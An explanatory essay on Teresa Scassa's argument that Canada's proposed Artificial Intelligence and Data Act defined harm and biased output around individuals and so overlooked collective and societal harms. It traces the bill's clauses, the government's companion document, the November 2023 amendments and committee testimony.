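# Teresa Scassa's critique of how Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined harm

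## The bill and its definitions of harm and biased output

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law that would have required companies to find and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The government introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, but it never passed. Teresa Scassa, who holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa, argued in *Regulating AI in Canada* (Canadian Bar Review, 2023) that AIDA treated harm as measurable and suffered by individuals, and so overlooked groups and communities. The argument concerns a few lines in clause 5(1), but much of the rest of AIDA depended on them.

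### From introduction to prorogation

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry introduced Bill C-27, which contained three statutes, on 16 June 2022. Two of them, a privacy law for the private sector and a tribunal to hear appeals under it, revived an earlier bill that had died before the 2021 election. The third, AIDA, was new, and Scassa reports that it surprised many people because no public discussion or consultation had preceded it. The prime minister's written instructions to the minister, dated December 2021, mentioned AI only in connection with technical standards, international coordination and support for research and innovation. The Dais, a policy institute, also says in its comments on the bill, *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (2023), that the government gave no public notice of AIDA, though it relies partly on Scassa for this.

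Scassa contrasts AIDA's development with that of Canada's existing private-sector privacy statute, which Parliament built around a model code developed through consultation with many stakeholders. AIDA's definition of harm did not come from such a process, and outside groups had no chance to object to it until it was already before Parliament.

The House of Commons approved the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023, in two votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to committee. The Parliament of Canada's record of the bill, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), lists 34 committee meetings between September 2023 and September 2024. The minister proposed extensive amendments in November 2023, but Scassa's article deals with the text as introduced. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General accepted Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request to prorogue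 Parliament. That ended the session, and AIDA died without a final vote. As the law firm Blakes explained in *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025), prorogation ends every pending bill, and a government that wants to revive one has to reintroduce it and start again.

### Risk regulation

AIDA was a form of risk regulation, which requires firms to look for dangers and reduce them in advance, whereas tort law determines who must pay after an injury. Scassa relies mainly on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski for the theory of risk regulation. Kaminski sorts its tools into precautionary measures, risk assessment and mitigation, and monitoring once a product is on the market.

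Kaminski's case for using these tools on AI begins with the weakness of individual lawsuits as an alternative. People harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove in court what caused their loss, and Scassa adds that trade secrets and the complexity of the algorithms and data would make such a lawsuit very expensive. Some losses are also hard to quantify. Rules that apply at the design stage can address a fault for everyone it would affect, without individuals having to invoke their rights one at a time. Kaminski also notes that many researchers already favour such tools, including licensing and impact assessments, and that AI poses many dangers that nobody can yet specify.

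Scassa also emphasizes that when a legislature regulates discrimination as a risk, it accepts some discrimination as a foreseeable by-product of a useful activity, to be minimized where possible. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, AIDA banned no type of AI system outright. It also did not let injured people sue or file complaints under it, so they would have had to turn to tort, contract, privacy or human rights law.

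A scheme like this depends heavily on which risks the legislature tells firms to look for. Scassa quotes the regulation scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, who observe that how people construe a risk "will shape the manner in which it is then assessed and managed". AIDA named two risks, harm and biased output.

### Clause 5(1)

The bill defined three kinds of harm. The first was "physical or psychological harm to an individual", which would cover an injury from a badly controlled machine or a mental illness that a chatbot had made worse. The second was damage to "an individual's property", so it did not cover damage to a hall or water supply that a community owned in common. The third was "economic loss to an individual", such as lost wages. The list was closed because the clause used "means", the word drafters use for a complete definition, rather than "includes".

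The choice of "individual" is significant because the bill also used a wider term. AIDA placed its duties on a "person", which clause 2 extended to trusts, partnerships, unincorporated associations and any other legal entity. Its penalty provisions set separate fines for "a person who is not an individual". An unincorporated association could therefore have been responsible for an AI system under AIDA, but any losses it suffered from one would not have counted as harm.

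The definition of biased output was longer, and each element narrowed it:

- There had to be an output: content that an AI system generated, or a decision, recommendation or prediction that it made. These four kinds match the bill's definition of an AI system itself, which Thomasen (2023), a law professor at the University of British Columbia, reproduced in a presentation on the bill.
- The output had to differentiate adversely, "directly or indirectly". The second adverb brought in criteria that look neutral but work against people with a protected trait.
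- The differentiation had to be "without justification". Cabinet could make regulations on what counted as a justification.
- It had to occur "in relation to an individual".
- It had to rest on one or more of the prohibited grounds in section 3 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex, age or disability, or on a combination of them. An output that disfavoured older women, but neither older men nor younger women, could qualify.

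The definition of biased output excluded output whose purpose and effect were to prevent, reduce or eliminate disadvantages that "any group of individuals" suffered or was likely to suffer, where those disadvantages related to the prohibited grounds. This exception could have covered the output of a recruitment tool that gave extra weight to applicants with disabilities to offset their exclusion from a trade.

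All three branches of the definition of harm refer to "an individual" or "an individual's", as does the core of the definition of biased output. Groups appear only in the exception to biased output, which would permit measures that benefit them. Neither definition treats a group as the party harmed.

### The duties and powers that depended on the definitions

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down older women. Clause 7 would first have required the company to assess whether the software was a high-impact system. The bill left the criteria to regulations, which the government never made. If the software qualified, clause 8 would have required measures to identify, assess and mitigate "the risks of harm or biased output" from its use. Under clause 9 the company would have had to monitor whether those measures worked, and under clause 11 it would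 have had to publish a plain-language description of the system, including the measures. The definitions of harm and biased output would therefore have determined what the company looked for, monitored and told the public.

Clause 12 required the company to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system resulted, or was likely to result, in "material harm". The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* notes that the bill defined neither "material harm" nor "serious harm", and left the meaning of "material harm" to regulations. Those regulations could have settled how severe a harm had to be, but it would still have had to be a harm to an individual, because clause 5(1) defined harm that way. The law firm BLG (2022) read clause 12 this way within weeks of the bill's introduction, and its summary of the notice duty gave the definition of harm after the word "material".

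The minister's powers had similar conditions. Clause 14 let the minister demand records about a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use could result in harm or biased output. Clause 17 allowed an order to stop using the system or offering it for use, but required reasonable grounds to believe that it posed "a serious risk of imminent harm". Under the same threshold, clause 28 let the minister publish information about a system without the company's consent if publication was essential to prevent the harm. The minister could not publish personal information or confidential business information.

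Clause 39 carried the heaviest penalties. It made it an offence to make an AI system available, without lawful excuse, while knowing or being reckless about whether its use was likely to harm an individual seriously, in body or mind, or to do substantial damage to an individual's property, if the system then caused such harm or damage. It also covered anyone who made a system available intending to defraud the public and to cause "substantial economic loss to an individual", if the system caused that loss. A company faced a fine of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of its gross global revenues, whichever was greater, and an individual faced up to five years less a day in prison. The definitions in clause 5(1) applied only to Part 1 of AIDA, and clause 39 was in Part 2, but the drafters repeated the restriction to individuals in clause 39.

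Biased output had a smaller role in this chain than harm. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) compiles the bill's text clause by clause, and it shows that the original clauses 8 and 14 mention biased output, while clauses 12, 17, 28 and 39 do not. The ranking software's discrimination would have been enough by itself to require mitigation and to justify a demand for records. But the minister would also have needed to identify an imminent harm to an applicant before ordering the company to stop. That might not have been difficult, since a person who misses out on a job loses income. It would have been harder with a system whose discriminatory output caused no particular person to lose money, property or health.

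The general enforcement provisions only enforced duties set out elsewhere in the bill. The minister could order an audit on reasonable grounds to believe that a company had contravened clauses 6 to 12, and could then order it to act on the audit's findings. Contravening those clauses was also an offence, with fines for companies of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of gross global revenues. Nearly all the duties that concerned risks to people referred back to harm or biased output. The main exception was clause 6, on the anonymization of data, which applied whether or not a system was high-impact. AIDA did not require companies to look for or report any other damage that fell outside clause 5(1), and it gave the minister no power to stop a system because of such damage.

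### Individual, collective and societal harm

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, developed terms for such omissions in the context of European law the year before AIDA appeared. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Smuha treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right, and distinguishes harms by whose interest is set back.

Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as a person of colour who suffers discrimination because of a biased facial recognition system. Smuha defines collective harm as the sum of such harms across the members of a group. In the same example, the system wrongs all the people of colour on whom it is used, even if they are strangers to one another. Societal harm goes beyond those sums and affects an interest that everyone shares. One of Smuha's examples is the use of personal data to profile and manipulate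 voters to sway an election. This also harms citizens who were not profiled, because they too have an interest in a fair vote.

The three kinds of harm can occur together. Biased facial recognition can also cause societal harm, because people who never pass in front of the cameras still have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

Scassa's article refers to "group or collective harms" and to effects on communities, but it does not use this three-part scheme or separate collective from societal harm. Its sense of "collective" is also broader than Smuha's, because it includes harm to the shared position of a group, which may not show in the losses of any one member. If collective harm were only the sum of members' losses, a statute that covered every member's loss would also cover the collective harm, and a definition based on individual harm would leave out much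 less.

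## Why a definition built on the individual misses harm to groups

Scassa's argument about harm starts from Baldwin and Black's point about how people interpret risks. A company that has to look for injuries to individuals will design its tests and records around individuals, so it may never collect the information needed to reveal an effect on a group.

### The choice of frame

Baldwin and Black attribute the framing of risks to several influences, including ideology, limited resources and political pressure. Scassa sees political pressure in AIDA's narrow treatment of data. Regulators who want to keep public support tend to define risks as the public already perceives them. The government's Digital Charter, the set of commitments behind Bill C-27, had led Canadians to expect rules about personal data. AIDA therefore dealt with anonymization, the risk that someone could re-identify anonymized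 data, and discriminatory bias. It did not require companies to use data of sufficient quality or fit for their purpose.

Scassa argues that the bill's framing of harm as "individual and quantifiable" reflected "a distinct ideological perspective" that avoided the more complicated ideas of collective harm and systemic discrimination. As evidence of ideology in the bill, Scassa points to the lack of consultation, the apparent plan to adopt industry-led standards, and the decision to give oversight to the ministry that also supports the Canadian AI industry. These facts show whom the government trusted to run the scheme, but they are weaker evidence of why the drafters wrote "an individual" in clause 5(1). The drafters may have preferred a concept that courts already knew how to apply, and the article does not rule this out.

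Two other examples of risk regulation cover communities, so the drafters could have done the same. The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs its own use of automated decision systems, already used broader terms. Under the Directive, officials assess a system's impact on the rights, health and well-being of "individuals or communities", on the economic interests of "individuals, entities, or communities", and on "the ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem". Scassa also cites the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, which considers impacts on "individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment, and the planet".

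However, the NIST framework is voluntary, and the Directive applies only within the federal government. AIDA would have exposed companies to fines and individuals to prison, and a legislature has good reason to define a harm tightly when someone can go to prison for causing it. That reason could justify narrow wording in the clause 39 offence. It is less persuasive for clause 8, which would have required companies to look for and reduce risks, although a company that failed to do so could also have been fined.

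The Directive does not refer to communities in every item. The version that Scassa presented at a conference in May 2023 also lists "the equality, dignity, privacy, and autonomy of individuals", so even the government's broader rules treated equality as an interest of individuals.

### Harms that are difficult to measure

Scassa's objection to the emphasis on quantifiable harm draws on a general argument about risk regulation. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that such regulation works best on quantifiable problems and can make other harms invisible. A regulator can set a maximum level for a toxic chemical and check whether a factory has exceeded it. Requiring an AI system to be fair is much harder, because there is no agreed unit for setting a standard of fairness or measuring performance against it. As an example of what regulators can leave out, Kaminski cites the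 legal scholar Daniel Farber's observation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk.

Numbers can also hide policy decisions. Kaminski describes how regulators who had only animal studies of carcinogens converted the results to humans using a factor of one hundred, chosen more by intuition than by science. Kaminski adds that the people risk regulation overlooks are typically already marginalized.

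Yet the difficulty of measuring harm is also one reason to prefer risk regulation to lawsuits. Scassa notes that a growing number of class actions over data breaches have failed because the claimants could not quantify their individual losses or could not connect an identity theft to a particular breach. She therefore finds it "odd" that AIDA's definition of harm emphasized quantification. If a legislature chooses risk regulation because losses are hard to prove, it gives up part of the advantage by defining harm as the kind of loss a claimant could prove.

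One can recommend risk regulation for harms that are hard to measure and also say that it handles them badly, because the two claims concern different measurements. A court needs a figure for each claimant's loss, whereas a regulator needs some measure of how a system performs. The regulator can sometimes get that without knowing any individual's loss, for example by comparing the rates at which software selects members of two groups. But an effect such as alienation is difficult to measure either way, and adding the word "communities" to a statute would not help a company test for it.

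Scassa is right to say only that AIDA's language "suggests quantifiability". Psychological harm is harder to quantify than damage to a car, and the bill did not require any measured loss for output to count as biased. Cofone (2024), in *Brief in support of witness presentation*, told the House of Commons committee studying the bill that including psychological harm was an important step beyond frameworks that recognized only physical and economic harm. Cofone, who holds a research chair in AI law at McGill University, still wanted the definition to include communities, citing Scassa's blog post *Explaining the AI and Data Act* (March 2023). The text of clause 5(1) supports the objection about individuals more firmly than the one about quantification.

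### An invented hiring example

Scassa observes that some algorithmic biases "may be more evident when assessed in terms of collective impact". Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups apply for jobs through the same ranking software, and that employers interview everyone who scores above a threshold. The first group receives 100 interviews and the second receives 60. If the software had treated the groups alike, the second group would also have received about 100, so it lost about 40 interviews to bias. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about once in a thousand times.

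The system rejected 940 applicants from the second group, and an unbiased system would still have rejected 900 of them. Without further information, the probability that any one of them lost an interview because of bias is therefore 40/940, or about 4 per cent. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so none of the 940 could prove their case from these figures alone, even though the group as a whole has strong evidence of bias.

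The pattern is also hard to see in small amounts of data. An employer with 50 applicants from each group would interview about five from the first and three from the second, a difference that chance alone would often produce. A company that sold the software to twenty such employers could detect a bias that no single employer could. AIDA placed most of its obligations on suppliers, so it could have applied to the company best able to detect the bias.

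Harm to an individual is sometimes easier to prove than the example suggests, because the outcomes may not be the only evidence. Someone with access to the software could change the group recorded for an applicant, run the application again and see whether the score crossed the threshold. This test would work less well if the software inferred group membership from postal codes or gaps in employment, and rejected applicants seldom have access to the software.

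The 40 missed interviews are still losses to individuals, even if nobody can say which individuals. AIDA referred to "economic loss to an individual" and did not require that the person be identifiable, so a company could have counted these losses when it assessed risks. Bias is hard to prove from a single case, but that does not show that the definition excluded the resulting harm.

The definition excluded more of the harm when the effect on a group went beyond the sum of its members' losses. Scassa gives the examples of "continued poverty, alienation, and disenfranchisement" without explaining how an AI system would cause them. Poverty consists largely of economic loss to individuals, although it also affects people who never dealt with the system, such as the children of rejected applicants. Alienation might count as psychological harm if it were severe enough. Disenfranchisement fits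 Scassa's argument best, because people can lose influence over public life without losing health, property or money.

Some members of the second group might also hear that these employers rarely call people like them, and decide not to apply. The software would have produced no output about them, so they could hardly have been the subjects of biased output. A company that examined only its applicants would not find them.

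### Where proof of individual loss would have mattered

Scassa also argues that it may be difficult to prove what caused harm to an individual. That difficulty would have made little difference to AIDA's main duties. Clause 8 concerned harm or biased output that "could result" from a system, so the company in the example would have had to respond to the gap between 10 and 6 per cent even without knowing which applicants had lost an interview. If the groups differed by race or another listed ground, the gap would have been evidence of biased output.

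The duty in clause 12 to notify the minister covered likely harm, so a company could have had to report without identifying a victim. But the bill did not say whether the company should decide if harm was material for each person separately or add the losses together. A loss that might seem trivial when one person misses an interview might not seem so when 40 people do. Until regulations settled this, the company would have had to judge for itself whether it had anything to report. A definition that included harm to a group would have given it a clear reason to consider the total.

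Clause 39 would have required the most proof, because the offence depended on harm that a system had actually caused. It would not have covered the missed interviews, however good the evidence, because economic loss counted only where there was an intent to defraud the public. A different invented case shows the problem of causation better. If a chatbot raised the rate of serious depression among its users from 2 to 3 per cent, it would be responsible for a third of the cases. But the chance that it had harmed any particular depressed user would be only one in three, and prosecutors would have had to prove that it had beyond a reasonable doubt.

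An offence based on harm to users as a group might have covered the chatbot, but the one in clause 39, which focuses on individuals, probably would not have. Scassa does not discuss whether Parliament should make people criminally liable on statistical evidence of this kind.

### Human rights law and the missing complaint route

The Canadian Human Rights Act, the source of AIDA's prohibited grounds, already allowed people to complain about discrimination in areas such as employment, housing and services. Banks are under federal jurisdiction, so an applicant marked down by a bank's ranking software could have complained to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, and the same software could also have come under AIDA. Scassa describes this overlap as a division of labour, with AIDA applying in advance and the human rights statute allowing people to complain and seek compensation afterwards.

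AIDA itself gave neither individuals nor groups a way to file complaints. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken, or was likely to break, another law, the minister could have passed information to the Canadian Human Rights Commission but would not have had to. Scassa suggested that the government could instead have given the Commission "a clearer and more proactive role" in regulating discriminatory bias in AI, because of its experience with human rights.

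A complaint route would have been especially useful for bias like that in the hiring example. No single applicant had much evidence, but a community organization that collected several hundred rejections might have noticed the pattern. Kaminski similarly argues that risk regulation can become static when injured people cannot sue, because lawsuits provide feedback that can lead to new rules. Adding groups to the definition of harm would have changed what companies had to look for, but it would not have given a community anywhere to take its own evidence.

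Treating discrimination as a risk also affects how a regulator weighs it against the benefits of AI. Scassa quotes a warning from a draft of Kaminski's article that even "immense individual harms" may be dismissed in a risk analysis when the collective benefits are large. The minister who would have overseen AIDA was also responsible for advancing Canada's national AI strategy, and so had a strong interest in those benefits. If only harm to individuals counts, while benefits count across the whole economy, the comparison favours the technology from the start. Scassa does not put it quite this way, but it follows from Kaminski's warning and the wording of clause 5(1).

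A person who suffers unjustified discrimination can seek a remedy under human rights law, but AIDA offered none. This difference remains even though one could argue that any law permitting a useful but imperfect technology accepts some remaining harm, and that human rights law also allows some justified differences in treatment.

### R. v. R.D.S. and disagreement about bias

The 2023 article says little about what counts as bias. Scassa (2024), in *A Reasonable Apprehension of AI Bias*, examines that question through *R. v. R.D.S.*, a Canadian case about a judge's impartiality. In 1993, a white police officer in Halifax, Nova Scotia, arrested R.D.S., a Black 15-year-old from the city, who was charged with offences including assaulting the officer. They were the only witnesses at trial, and their accounts conflicted. Judge Sparks, a Black woman, acquitted R.D.S. and remarked that police officers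 "do overreact, particularly when they're dealing with nonwhite groups".

The prosecution appealed, arguing that a reasonable person could doubt the judge's impartiality, and two Nova Scotia courts agreed. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the argument six to three, although two judges in the majority criticized the remarks.

Scassa acknowledges that a judge's impartiality is a different legal question from discrimination under human rights law. The case is still relevant because experienced judges disagreed about whether the same remarks showed prejudice or knowledge of the local community. Scassa argues that risk-based approaches tend to start from an assumed consensus about what bias is and how it appears. Calling the two groups in the hiring example "equally qualified" relied on the same kind of assumption. A real company would have to decide what counts as a qualification,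 and a requirement such as an unbroken employment history might seem neutral to the people who wrote it.

The company would also need to know which group each applicant belonged to. Scassa notes that adequate data about racialized communities is so lacking that Ontario and British Columbia have passed laws to collect more, while trying to prevent its harmful use.

The 2024 article also criticizes AIDA for apparently treating bias and discrimination as the same thing. A system might be unfair to people in rural areas, for example, but most Canadian human rights statutes would not recognize this as discrimination. If the two groups in the hiring example were urban and rural applicants, the rural applicants would lose just as many interviews, but the gap alone would not count as biased output under AIDA. This problem is separate from the restriction to individuals, because a longer list of grounds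 of discrimination could correct it without protecting groups as such.

Scassa also objects to the focus on "output" because it directs attention to the machine and away from the people and institutions that design and use it. The NIST framework includes a category of systemic bias, which can exist in an organization's practices and in society as well as in data. It notes that a system with fairly balanced predictions across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or those affected by the digital divide. Such a system might produce no biased output under AIDA's definition and still exclude a group. The NIST example shows more clearly than the 2023 article how a test of individual outputs could miss systemic discrimination.

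Supporters of automated decisions reply that human decision-makers can hide their prejudices by emphasizing other reasons, while a company can monitor a system's decisions and correct them. Scassa calls these "serious arguments" but says they depend partly on the idea that better data and algorithms are the solution. A common safeguard is to involve a person in the decision, which AIDA did not require. The Directive does require a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases.

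Scassa doubts that this safeguard is enough, because such rules pay little attention to who that person is. In *R.D.S.*, the judge's identity and experience were central to the dispute over whether there was bias. Scassa welcomes a proposal by Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues to give marginalized people a central role in assessing the fairness of AI, but says such proposals are rare.

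## Whether the bill covered group harm after all

The government maintained that AIDA did protect groups. It made this case in March 2023, nine months after introducing the bill, in a policy paper known as the companion document. BLG, in *The AIDA companion document* (2023), considered the policy paper particularly helpful because the bill left many core concepts to regulations. But the policy paper only stated the government's intentions and would not have become law even if Parliament had passed the bill.

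### The government's case

The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* has a section on individual harms, collective harms and biased output. In it, the government argued that a harm becomes more severe when it spreads across a group, and that vulnerable groups such as children may face greater risks and need specific protective measures. It also described AIDA as the first legal framework in Canada to deal with systemic bias in commercial AI. Human rights commissions can act when someone complains, but people may never learn that an AI system has treated them unfairly. A biased system could harm marginalized communities on a large scale before anyone objected. AIDA would have required companies to look for the bias in advance.

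The word "indirectly" in the definition of biased output partly supports this argument. Showing that a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages women requires comparing women's results with men's. A company looking for indirect bias would therefore have had to collect figures about groups, even though the definition covered only differentiation "in relation to an individual". This partly answers Scassa's worry that companies would overlook patterns visible only across a group.

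However, the government was describing harm to many individuals at once, which Smuha calls collective harm. It did not explain how AIDA would deal with effects, such as disenfranchisement, that go beyond those individuals' losses.

In its paper, the government also made the bill sound broader than it was. It wrote that harm "includes" the listed injuries, although the list in clause 5(1) was closed. Its description of biased output left out the requirement that the differentiation relate to an individual. A court would have applied the words of the statute. The paper could still have shaped the regulations, because the government planned to consider the scale of a system's use and the social and economic circumstances of the people affected when deciding which systems were high-impact. But Cabinet cannot change a definition in an Act by regulation unless the Act allows it.

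Thomasen, who testified before the House of Commons committee on behalf of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), noticed the same mismatch. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Thomasen called the companion document's discussion of collective rights "crucial" and said that the bill did not reflect it.

### Hiring tools and proxies

The government's best example is a biased hiring tool. Clause 5(1) covered both the applicants' lost wages and any bias on a listed ground. The companion document included employment screening among the systems of interest to the government, so regulations would probably have classified such a tool as high-impact.

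The bill's text did not cover people whom the tool's reputation had discouraged from applying. The companion document could not have brought them within its definition of harm, but they might have benefited anyway, because a company that corrected the bias for its applicants would also have removed other people's reason not to apply.

A proxy is information that stands in for a protected trait, as a postal code can stand in for race. The bill's words "directly or indirectly" covered proxies, and the Government of Canada confirmed this reading. It was harder to decide when a proxy was justified. The government gave the example of credit, where income often correlates with race and gender but is also relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. It would have accepted a difference that was "unavoidable in the context of real-world factors", but not one that arose because the system amplified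 the correlation or produced unfair results for specific people.

Suppose that differences in income alone would lead a lender to approve 70 per cent of applicants from one group and 60 per cent from another. If the lender's software approves 70 and 50 per cent, the government's test might excuse ten points of the 20-point gap but not the other ten. The bill left Cabinet to define "justification", so the test in the companion document could have supplied that definition once Cabinet had made it a regulation. The test could not have helped people whose postal code suggested they were poor, unless the code also tracked a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, because poverty is not one of them.

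### Election misinformation

Suppose a social media company's recommendation system spreads a false report that a candidate has withdrawn, and enough voters stay home to change the result. Nobody has been injured, had property damaged or lost income. The system has not treated anyone worse because of race, sex or another listed ground, and political belief is not one of the grounds. Clause 5(1) would therefore not have covered the damage to the election.

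The bill could have covered some related harms. A candidate who appeared in a fake sexual video might suffer psychological harm. If a system sent false polling dates mainly to voters of one race, its output might count as biased. In both cases the company would have had to address the effect on those people, and any protection for the election would have been incidental.

The companion document would have done little to extend the bill to group harm. It listed systems that "influence human behaviour at scale" among those of interest to the government, but the potential impacts it described were harms to psychological and physical health. Even if regulations had classified recommendation systems as high-impact, clause 8 would still have required companies to mitigate only harm, as the bill defined it, and biased output.

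Sam Andrey of The Dais told the committee that the definition would probably not capture election interference, damage to the environment or collective harms to children. The election example is more convincing than the one about children. A product that made many children anxious or depressed would cause psychological harm to each of them, and the definition covered psychological harm to individuals.

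Brenda McPhail, a public policy scholar at McMaster University, was more cautious about whether the law should cover recommendation systems. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 092* (2023), McPhail suggested that their cumulative effect at election time "could change our society", but said Canada had not had the public discussion needed to decide whether to include them.

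### Market instability

Automated trading is different, because a market crash causes individuals a lot of economic loss. Clause 5(1) would have covered a person's losses on shares they held directly, but not a company's or pension fund's own losses, or a general loss of confidence that made banks stop lending.

The larger obstacle was that clause 8 dealt separately with the risks from each system's use. Twenty firms might each use software that sells shares whenever the market falls by 2 per cent. If each firm's sales alone would push prices down by a further half a per cent, each may reasonably conclude that its system poses little danger. But if all twenty sell together and the effects add up, prices fall by another 10 per cent. No firm could discover this by testing its own software, and adding "or a community" to the definition of harm would not have changed that.

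The companion document did not list trading systems. It also proposed considering how well other laws already regulated a risk, which would have been a reason to leave trading to financial regulators.

### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee the text of the government's amendments and a rationale for them. In these documents, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2023) acknowledged that people had asked it to consider "broad impacts on society and human rights" as well as harm and biased output. Fekete, Ip and Kardash, in *Key features and implications of ISED's sweeping amendments*, called the amendments "a wholesale change to the initial statutory framework". But the consolidated text by Austin and colleagues shows that the wording of the definitions of harm and biased output did not change.

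The definition of a high-impact system did change. Instead of leaving the criteria to regulations, the amendments listed seven classes of use in a schedule:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who receives services, at what cost and in what order
- the use of biometric data to identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
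- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
- policing

ISED came closest to conceding Scassa's point when it included the class for online content. It explained that biases in these systems might not immediately affect anyone's health, well-being or livelihood, but could have "broad impacts on fairness and autonomy". It included the class because of the systems' "broad and cumulative societal roles". Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had told the committee in October that it was puzzling to include search and social media algorithms. Their inclusion makes more sense as an attempt to address societal harm, but the duties attached to the class did not fit that purpose.

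Under the new section 10, a company would have had to assess the "adverse impacts" that could result from a high-impact system. The amendments did not define "adverse impacts", so the term could have included effects on an election. The company would then have had to mitigate "any risks of harm or biased output", but "harm" and "biased output" kept their old definitions. A platform might therefore have had to record that its ranking system could distort an election without having to do anything about it.

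The government could have replied that section 10 also required companies to take "all measures prescribed by regulation". Cabinet might have used regulations to require measures against wider harms. This reading is reasonable, but it would have left the protection of groups and elections to regulations that Cabinet did not have to make.

Under one of the new provisions, Cabinet would have had to consider the risk of adverse impacts on "the economy or any other aspect of Canadian society", as well as on individuals, before adding, changing or removing a class of high-impact use. That would have given Cabinet a reason to add trading systems, which none of the seven classes covered. Cabinet would also have had to consider whether another law already regulated the use adequately. Even if it had added trading systems, the firms would have had to mitigate only harm and biased output.

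The amendments did more about election misinformation through duties that did not depend on the definition of harm. Companies that built general-purpose systems able to generate text, images, audio or video would have had to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could recognize the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. Anyone operating a system that people could mistake for a human would have had to tell them that it was AI. These rules might have exposed a fake video of a candidate, but they would not have stopped a ranking system from spreading a lie written by a person.

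Two changes to enforcement also bore on group harm. The minister could have ordered a company to withdraw a system that could not be made to comply with the law, even if no serious harm was imminent. A hiring tool whose bias could not be corrected might have met that test. Operators of high-impact systems would have had to let users give feedback, but the user of a hiring tool is usually the employer, so this would not necessarily have given rejected applicants or their communities a way to report a pattern of bias.

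### Scassa's response

In October 2023, before the government released the text, Scassa told the committee of "very substantial concerns" about AIDA but spent the opening statement on the privacy part of Bill C-27. According to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*, Scassa also objected that the government's plans to clarify which systems AIDA would cover left "the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation". The definitions did stay the same, which supports that objection.

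After the bill had died, Scassa returned to the amendments in testimony recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology in the 45th Parliament*. Scassa described their classes as mainly "human-oriented" and pointed out that industrial and manufacturing systems can also pose serious risks. Scassa acknowledged that the government could have added more classes by regulation. This criticism differs from the one about groups, since a factory failure may injure identifiable workers, but it shows that the list of classes could exclude a harm that clause 5(1) plainly covered.

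### What other critics proposed

Several other witnesses wanted Parliament to change the definition itself. Cofone proposed a redraft that added the words "or community" and included dignitary harm, such as humiliating treatment, which need not cause illness or financial loss. In support, Cofone cited a recital in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act that recognized immaterial harm and harm to "public interests".

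Cofone's redraft would have helped most with discrimination. It could have covered damage to a hall that a community owned, or a system that repeatedly produced degrading descriptions of an ethnic group. It would have helped less with elections, because it added communities as possible victims but did not add the loss of a fair vote as a harm, and a false report about a candidate need not humiliate anyone. To cover that loss, the definition would have had to mention democratic processes or the interests of society.

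Thomasen and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF) also wanted the definition to cover collective harm. Thomasen explained that the law has traditionally recognized physical, psychological and financial injuries to individuals, and that LEAF's suggested wording for section 5 responded to harms people experience collectively. Thomasen left the exact wording to the committee. LEAF also asked Parliament to apply AIDA to police and border agencies, whose errors, it said, threatened the safety and equality of marginalized people.

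Support for a wider definition also came from outside advocacy groups and academia. Alexander Jarvie, a partner at the business law firm Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg, told the committee in November 2023 that AIDA should deal with harms to groups or communities. On 5 December, a week after the minister's letter, the writer Erica Ifill told the committee that the definition was so individualized that it made the legislation "effectively toothless" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2023). Her claim goes too far, because the existing text would have required companies to look for bias in hiring and lending.

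Cofone also wanted a change beyond the definition of harm, arguing in testimony published on openparliament.ca that a single regulator with limited resources could not watch everything, and that courts should be able to compensate individuals and groups for tangible and intangible harm.

### The case for a narrower law

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, thought AIDA already covered too much. ITIF's *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024) recommended strengthening existing laws to address specific risks instead of imposing strict rules on a broad range of AI systems. If Canada went ahead with a general law, ITIF wanted a narrower scope, exceptions for systems that posed little or no risk, and rules compatible with those of other countries.

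This argument is more persuasive for elections and financial markets than for hiring. Election law can prohibit specific deceptions, whether a person or a machine produces them, and financial regulators can examine trades from many firms. A general AI statute enforced by the industry ministry would have had no obvious advantage in either field. In hiring, however, human rights law relies heavily on complaints, and rejected applicants may not know that software has disadvantaged them. Strengthening that law would help only if it also made someone look for bias before anyone complained.

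Companies could also reasonably ask what a duty to prevent harm to groups would require of them. Proposed amendments to the European Union's AI Act, which referred to "groups of persons", raised a similar problem. In *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments*, Liubomir Nikiforov, a legal researcher in Brussels, wrote that key challenges included the lack of a clear definition of a group and the difficulty of explaining how an AI system affects one.

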